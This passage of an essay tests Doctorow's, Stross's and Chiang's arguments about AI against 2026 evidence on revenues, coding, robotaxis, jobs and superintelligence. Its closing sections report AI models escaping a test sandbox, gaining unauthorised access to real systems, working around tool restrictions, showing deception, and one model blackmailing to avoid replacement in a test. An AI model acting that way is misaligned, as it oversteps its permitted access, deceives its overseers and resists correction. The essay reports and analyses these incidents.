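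Doctorow compared the industry's revenue, which Morgan Stanley put at $45 billion a year, with an estimate by the consultancy Bain that it would need $2 trillion by 2030. A student at the lecture kept asking what anyone could do about the coming crash. Doctorow thought it was already too late to prevent one, but that bursting the bubble early would limit the damage.

Doctorow also cited two studies of AI's results so far. An MIT report found that 95 per cent of the companies that had tried AI had gained nothing or lost money. A University of Chicago paper found no significant effect on workers' earnings, hours or wages. The Chicago result is hard to reconcile with AI salesmen's claims, and also with Doctorow's own claim that bosses are already using AI to make workers' lives much worse.

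### Coding, the customer he missed

Computer programming has turned out to be a use of AI that pays well and tolerates mistakes. More than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, over $5 billion, came from businesses, though not only for coding. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes this share partly to the company's coding agents. Anthropic has done even better with corporate customers, mainly because of its coding tools, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

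The programs can now do very large jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described moving a software project of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, as the only engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from Engineer's Codex, covers a similar project at GitHub, which rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work with AI, and the AI cost about $120,000. He estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

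Doctorow's three groups don't account for how much the work of checking AI output varies from one use to another. A radiologist who checks an X-ray properly has to read it again, which takes as much work as reading it without AI. A programmer can run the code and a set of automated tests, then discard whatever fails. A mistake in a draft does very little harm, though it may be disastrous in finished software. AI is especially well suited to rewriting an existing program, because the old version shows what the new one should do.

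In the Washington speech, Doctorow acknowledged that AI could help programmers. He gave the example of a programmer who asks it for the code that controls a web page's appearance, then checks the result in several browsers. He objected that companies wanted to fire their experienced programmers and have the rest review machine-written code full of subtle errors. Such code may, for instance, call a software library that does not exist but has a plausible name. Criminals can then publish a harmful library under that name, and the program will load it.

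The danger is real, but Doctorow went further and told his audience that AI "can't do your job". In August 2026 he still maintained that AI could not replace the people bosses had fired to make room for it (Pluralistic, 2026). Daniel Miessler, in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, liked Doctorow's point about workers taking the blame, but thought his conclusions came from a weak understanding of what AI could do and where it was heading. The large rewrites support Miessler's view, but they do not prove that the price of the tools covers their cost, because a company can please its customers while selling at a loss.

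### Driverless cars after Cruise

Cruise was unrepresentative of driverless cars as a whole. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, but Cruise's rival Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

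Waymo's cars still have trouble with unusual situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

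A high-stakes use of AI can therefore reach many people without a human monitoring each trip from the driver's seat, and with fewer injuries. Doctorow's point about Cruise was also about money, and we can't tell from the number of rides or the crash rate whether a Waymo is cheaper to run than a taxi with a driver.

### Record losses and a record share sale

The crash Doctorow predicted had not come by early December 2026. He never gave a date, so this does not prove him wrong, but a forecast that a bubble will burst "eventually" is of little use to anyone deciding when to sell. He told Salon in June that the bubble had doubled from $700 billion to $1.4 trillion since he wrote the book.

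OpenAI's accounts still look much as he described. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion in one quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, adds that the loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, and calculates that OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the previous quarter.

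These totals allow a rough check of the claim that new customers add to the losses. Revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and the loss by $0.8 billion, so costs must have risen by about $4.1 billion, more than revenue, as Doctorow would expect. But those costs include developing new models as well as serving customers, and an additional customer does not raise development costs, so OpenAI could be making money on each customer and still losing money overall.

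OpenAI's growth then stalled. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that its annualised revenue, a full year's sales projected from recent business, was $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and 20 per cent below what the company had hoped for. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion fundraising round. Doctorow had warned in 2025 that AI companies' annualised figures were untrustworthy, and in October 2026 OpenAI gave a figure $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month earlier. Blake attributes part of the difference to a change in accounting.

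Anthropic was doing much better. On 19 November it became the first major AI laboratory to sell shares to the public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that the shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows.

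Reports put Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion when it began trading (Scripps News, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*) and $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). Landymore notes that OpenAI lost more in one quarter, including stock-based pay, than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding. A company can therefore sell large models without losses on OpenAI's scale.

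Investors set a share price by what they expect, and they can be wrong about a very good product. OpenAI has been seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If its business turned out to be worth $400 billion, an investor who bought at the higher price would lose more than 70 per cent, but OpenAI would still be an enormous company with useful products. Doctorow accepts this distinction. He calls AI a collection of tools that are sometimes very useful, and expects a crash to leave cheap chips, skilled statisticians and free models that run on ordinary computers. Some *Locus* readers who agreed that there was a bubble expected it to leave much more. One, who had lived through the dotcom crash, thought many investors would lose their money but the world would still change permanently.

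Doctorow is more concerned about who will bear the losses. He told Salon that early investors need only sell to the public before the collapse. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares in its sale for small investors. Those investors had made money by the end of the first day, but it is far too soon to judge whether they will lose money.

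### Who has lost work

The evidence on jobs is mixed, and the clearest signs of harm concern young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment has not noticeably fallen.

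Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so other causes may explain at least part of the decline.

None of this resembles the mass replacement that AI companies promise investors. Doctorow expected employers to target senior programmers first, because they are expensive and inclined to argue, but so far beginners seem to have suffered most.

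His and Chiang's larger complaint is about power at work, which is harder to measure. The journalist Brian Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he describes employers using the technology as leverage to make work less skilled and less secure. Interviews cannot establish how common this is, but employment figures can miss it, because a programmer who used to write software and now spends her days approving a machine's code still counts as employed.

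## Is the fear of superintelligence borrowed from science fiction?

Stross thinks the people who run the technology industry took their hopes and fears about AI from old stories. In his Stuttgart talk he offered "a heartfelt apology" for his part in their rise to power, as Werdmuller (2023) noted in *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus*. The talk's title refers to a 2021 joke by Alex Blechman, a writer and game designer. In the joke, a science fiction author says he invented the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale, and a technology company then announces that it has finally created the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

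Stross's Scientific American article begins with the politics of science fiction. Karl Schroeder told him that "every technology comes with an implied political agenda", and Stross thinks this is also true of imaginary technology. Hugo Gernsback, who founded the magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1926, published stories that combined capitalist success, the conquest of new frontiers and a belief that machines can solve social problems. His rival John W. Campbell, whom Stross calls a racist and a sexist, edited *Astounding Science Fiction* from 1937 to 1971 and promoted Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein. Because the genre recycles its own past, Stross compares it to a language model trained on the output of earlier models.

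The next step in the argument is that future billionaires read these stories as teenagers and missed the politics. Jeff Bezos prefers the giant orbital habitats proposed in the 1970s. Mark Zuckerberg spent $10 billion on the Metaverse, an idea from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. Elon Musk lands rockets on barges with names from Iain M. Banks's novels, which are about a socialist utopia. In a later example, Musk told Pentagon leaders in January 2026, "We want to make Star Trek real", according to Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026).

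Chiang also blames readers. He told Charlie Jane Anders that no author could write anything straightforward enough for Musk to understand as intended.

### Seven beliefs and a religion

Stross's last step is that these men's plans now amount to a religion. He takes the name for it from Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres. Their acronym, TESCREAL, covers seven overlapping beliefs:

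- Transhumanism: people should use technology to live longer and think better.
- Extropianism: an early, libertarian form of transhumanism that added space colonies and uploading minds to computers.
- Singularitarianism: the singularity is coming, and people should prepare for it.
- Cosmism: humanity should defeat death and spread through the universe.
- Rationalism: here, a movement that tries to improve human reasoning and worries a great deal about AI.
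- Effective altruism: people should work out how to do the most good with their money and time.
- Longtermism: the welfare of people in the distant future should count heavily in decisions now.

According to AFP, Gebru and Torres argued in a 2024 paper that the TESCREAL bundle helps drive the race to build machines smarter than people, and they traced it to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. Stross told AFP that TESCREAL is what happens when bright former Christians with an interest in technology "reinvent religion". In the talk, he called longtermism a secular religion because it gives humanity a destiny and makes anyone who doubts the plan a heretic. The blog post *…ever wonder why the 21st century feels like we're living…* reproduces the passage.

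Stross objects most to the arithmetic of longtermism. Suppose that ten trillion people could live in the future, and that a project lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. The project saves an expected 10,000 lives, so it ranks above a clinic certain to save 1,000 people today. A rich man can use this reasoning to justify almost anything he already wanted to do, because nobody can check the future population or the reduction in risk.

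But people can fear extinction without being longtermists. If AI had a ten per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be 800 million of the eight billion people now alive, without counting future generations. The acronym also groups together people who disagree about AI. Stross's examples include the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI unregulated, while many effective altruists want governments to restrain it. Stross writes that effective altruism discounts present suffering, but its supporters have given large sums for malaria nets.

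### Companies as runaway machines

Chiang had offered a different explanation in December 2017, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, written for BuzzFeed. He discussed Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries, keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and eventually destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang noticed that this machine behaves like a company that pursues growth no matter what harm it does. It lacks insight, by which he meant the ability to step back and see that a goal has become absurd. He thought billionaires expected a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they had built their own businesses that way.

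Later that month, Stross made a related comparison in the talk that Boing Boing (2017) covered under the heading "llcs are slow ais". A company follows rules and procedures, and it can pursue a goal that none of its employees cares about. Stross called Tesla a battery maximiser, since an electric car is a battery with wheels and seats. He used the comparison differently from Chiang. He thought the centuries-long history of companies could help people predict what AI would do.

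The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi extended this idea in a 2023 essay for the *Economist*. They argued that people already live with vast, inhuman systems, including markets and bureaucracies, and that language models are the latest of them.

Doctorow wrote in *The real AI fight*, a November 2023 blog post, that people who fear superintelligence and those who want to hasten it both wrongly believe that language models will become superintelligent. While they argue, he argued, they neglect the harm that employers, police forces and governments do with existing software. In his view, talk of runaway AI makes it easy to forget that somebody bought the system and chose how to use it.

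That is a sensible warning about blame, but it leaves open whether the owners can control what they have bought. The managers of a nuclear power station are responsible for a meltdown even if they cannot stop it.

### An analogy is not a refutation

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered Chiang a month later in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies, like imagined superintelligences, pursue a narrow goal and ignore the rest of what people value, but he did not see how this made the machines less likely. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, yet nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one.

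Alexander also distrusted the claim that billionaires were projecting their own faults onto machines. He had seen amateur therapists treat a patient who feared that her husband hated their children. They told her that she must secretly hate the children herself, then learned that the husband was abusing them. He also drew a comparison with Hollywood, where celebrities campaign about global warming and some powerful people have behaved terribly, but their behaviour has no bearing on what carbon dioxide does.

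Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was mainly writing about capitalism and using AI to illustrate it. One suggested worrying about both. Their reading is a fair defence of the essay as social criticism, but it also means the essay is not a reason to dismiss the risk from superintelligence.

Chiang did give one direct reason, which was that "superintelligence" was so poorly defined that it might as well mean a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems nobody can follow. Another reader replied that if superintelligence could take any form, nobody should assume that most forms would be safe. Insight may not make a machine safe either. Alexander observed that Facebook's employees know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has little incentive to act on this. A machine could likewise understand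 that people do not want a planet of strawberries and still plant them.

### Can a program make itself smarter?

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, Chiang attacked the theory itself, Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in which each machine designs a better one. He argued that the idea became "less plausible" the more closely one examined its assumptions (quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*).

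One of his examples is a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. Suppose a programmer writes a compiler that produces fast programs. She has to build it with an older compiler that produces slow ones, so her new compiler runs slowly. She can then use it to compile its own code, which gives her a fast compiler that produces fast programs. If she does this again, she gets the same program back, because the compiler has already applied every method it contains. Any further improvement needs a new idea, which the compiler can't come up with.

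Chiang accepts that civilisation as a whole has improved itself, because inventions such as better numerals helped people invent more. But that took many people and a very long time.

The compiler comparison is weaker now than in 2021, because language models have since found new mathematics, and a program that can do that might also find a better way to train programs. Whether this would lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If the first round of redesign adds 10 per cent of the machine's original ability, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the total gain will never pass 20 per cent. If each round adds more than the last, the total has no limit. Chiang's essay gives reasons to expect shrinking gains, but it cannot rule out growing ones.

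### Where the idea came from

Stross's argument has the same gap as Chiang's 2017 essay. Even if every billionaire got the fear of superintelligence from science fiction, the fear could still be correct, just as a flight around the moon was possible although Jules Verne wrote about one first. Stross's history may explain why the idea appeals to certain people, and perhaps why they have examined it so little, but finding out whether it is true requires studying the machines.

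The historical claim is partly right. When Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, he remarked that few people outside science fiction had raised the problem of keeping a superintelligent machine under control. "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously," he added. Alexander credits the modern theory to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, as evidence that it did not begin with Silicon Valley tycoons. But in the 1990s both men took part in the Extropians mailing list, which Stross drew on for *Accelerando*.

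Some of the industry's ideas that look like science fiction began as speculation by scientists, which novelists then borrowed. Good and Vinge were both mathematicians, and Good had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stross, Charles*, Vinge's singularity has influenced Stross's career more than anything else.

The evidence is weakest for Russian cosmism, which grew out of Nikolai Fyodorov's nineteenth-century religious philosophy and which Stross presents as a source of the Californian beliefs. One commenter on his talk knew of no evidence that cosmism had influenced the American transhumanists of the 1990s, and objected that two groups could have arrived at the ideas of immortality and space travel independently. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel did borrow the name for *A Cosmist Manifesto*, but only in 2010. Genovese, in *The Enchanted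 Biopolitics of Dark Cosmism*, compares the company Ambrosia, which tested transfusions from young people to older ones, with the blood exchanges of the cosmist Aleksandr Bogdanov. The resemblance is striking, but it does not show that the company got the idea from him.

*In defense of science fiction*, by the economist Noah Smith, takes seriously the Torment Nexus joke, in which a company misunderstands a warning. Smith recalled that Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker* to warn people about bond trading and then heard from fans who wanted to become bond traders. But he thought Stross had moved from this argument to a very different one, that the stories associated with Gernsback and Campbell were enthusiastic about conquest and machines, and that the billionaires understood them correctly.

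The dates also make Gernsback a less likely influence. Musk, Thiel and Andreessen were teenagers in the 1980s, when the fashionable science fiction was cyberpunk, with its ruined cities and brutal corporations. They may have read it as a forecast of a world they would need to escape, which would explain the interest in Mars better than a taste for Gernsback does.

Farrell makes a stronger case for the older stories in *We need to escape the Gernsback Continuum*. He connects them with technocracy, a movement that wanted engineers to run society, and finds the same rhetoric in Andreessen's writing about software. This supports a claim about the industry's political style. Farrell and Dan Wang returned to the subject in an August 2026 *Financial Times* essay, which Farrell summarises on his page *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?* (2026). They wrote that technology companies like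 to describe their ambitions in terms of the fiction of Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, but that the future increasingly resembles Dick's novels, with their unhinged billionaires and machines that claim to be conscious.

Science fiction writers also disagree about the danger. Vinge took it seriously, and so does David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, although he doubts that a pause in research would help. In a 2023 essay for *Wired*, Brin assumed that AI systems would become powerful enough to need checks, and proposed giving them separate, traceable identities so that they could compete and expose one another's wrongdoing, as rival lawyers do.

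### The warnings of 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two current Anthropic employees supported him in a personal capacity, according to *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction this decade above ten per cent. Samuel Marks, who works on how people can supervise AI, said that those closest to the technology were the most alarmed and that competition kept them building it.

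Solnit (2026) reports in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* that some people suspected a publicity stunt, although Coxon had denied it was one. He also said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, the opposite of what Stross's fundraising theory would predict. The timing would also be odd for a stunt, since Anthropic was about ten weeks from selling shares to the public.

Sincere belief does not make the forecast accurate, any more than it makes a religion true. Gilman agrees with a critic who thought Hubinger's figure had no real basis. But Marks's explanation brings the researchers closer to Chiang. If companies keep building something they consider deadly because their rivals will build it if they don't, unrestrained capitalism is one of the causes of the risk.

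The models' behaviour is better evidence than anyone's beliefs about them. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

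Anthropic later found a fourth case and searched about 481 million records for more. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude's instructions in all four cases described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the real internet. The cases are therefore weaker evidence of Claude's willingness to break into a real system than the headlines suggested. They also fit Doctorow's view that one should look for the people who set up the machine.

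The milder cases are harder to attribute to a false description. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of the latest as critical but took months to discover or disclose them.

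OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Billionaires who stop at nothing, as Chiang describes them, would presumably have released the model.

Several of these programs treated a restriction as an obstacle to the task, as the strawberry picker does in Musk's example, though on a small scale. None tried to conquer anything. In 2017 Chiang could say that this behaviour existed only in companies and in the imagination of their owners, but by the end of 2026 engineers had recorded it in software. These records do not show that it will grow into a threat to humanity.

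Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself, because it requires an intelligence general enough to overpower humanity but unable to notice that its orders have become absurd. They think a truly general intelligence would stop and question the orders. They say language models cannot do this because the models are "plot extenders" that continue whatever story their instructions have begun. They therefore see the incidents as evidence of the technology's limits, not of AIs going rogue.

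This applies Chiang's point about insight to real programs, and the same reply works against it. A program does not have to be intelligent in Archer and Suhendra's full sense to break into a company's servers. The people who signed the extinction statement are afraid of something like a program that is very good at carrying out plans and very bad at questioning them, whether or not it is called intelligent. Archer and Suhendra themselves accept that the systems pose real risks.

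If they are right about plots, science fiction may also matter in a way that Stross's argument leaves out. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including many stories about computers that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off. Archer and Suhendra mention an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. This happened in a test with a made-up company. A model in that position could be continuing a story that is common in its training text. It could do the same outside a test, with access to a real company's email.
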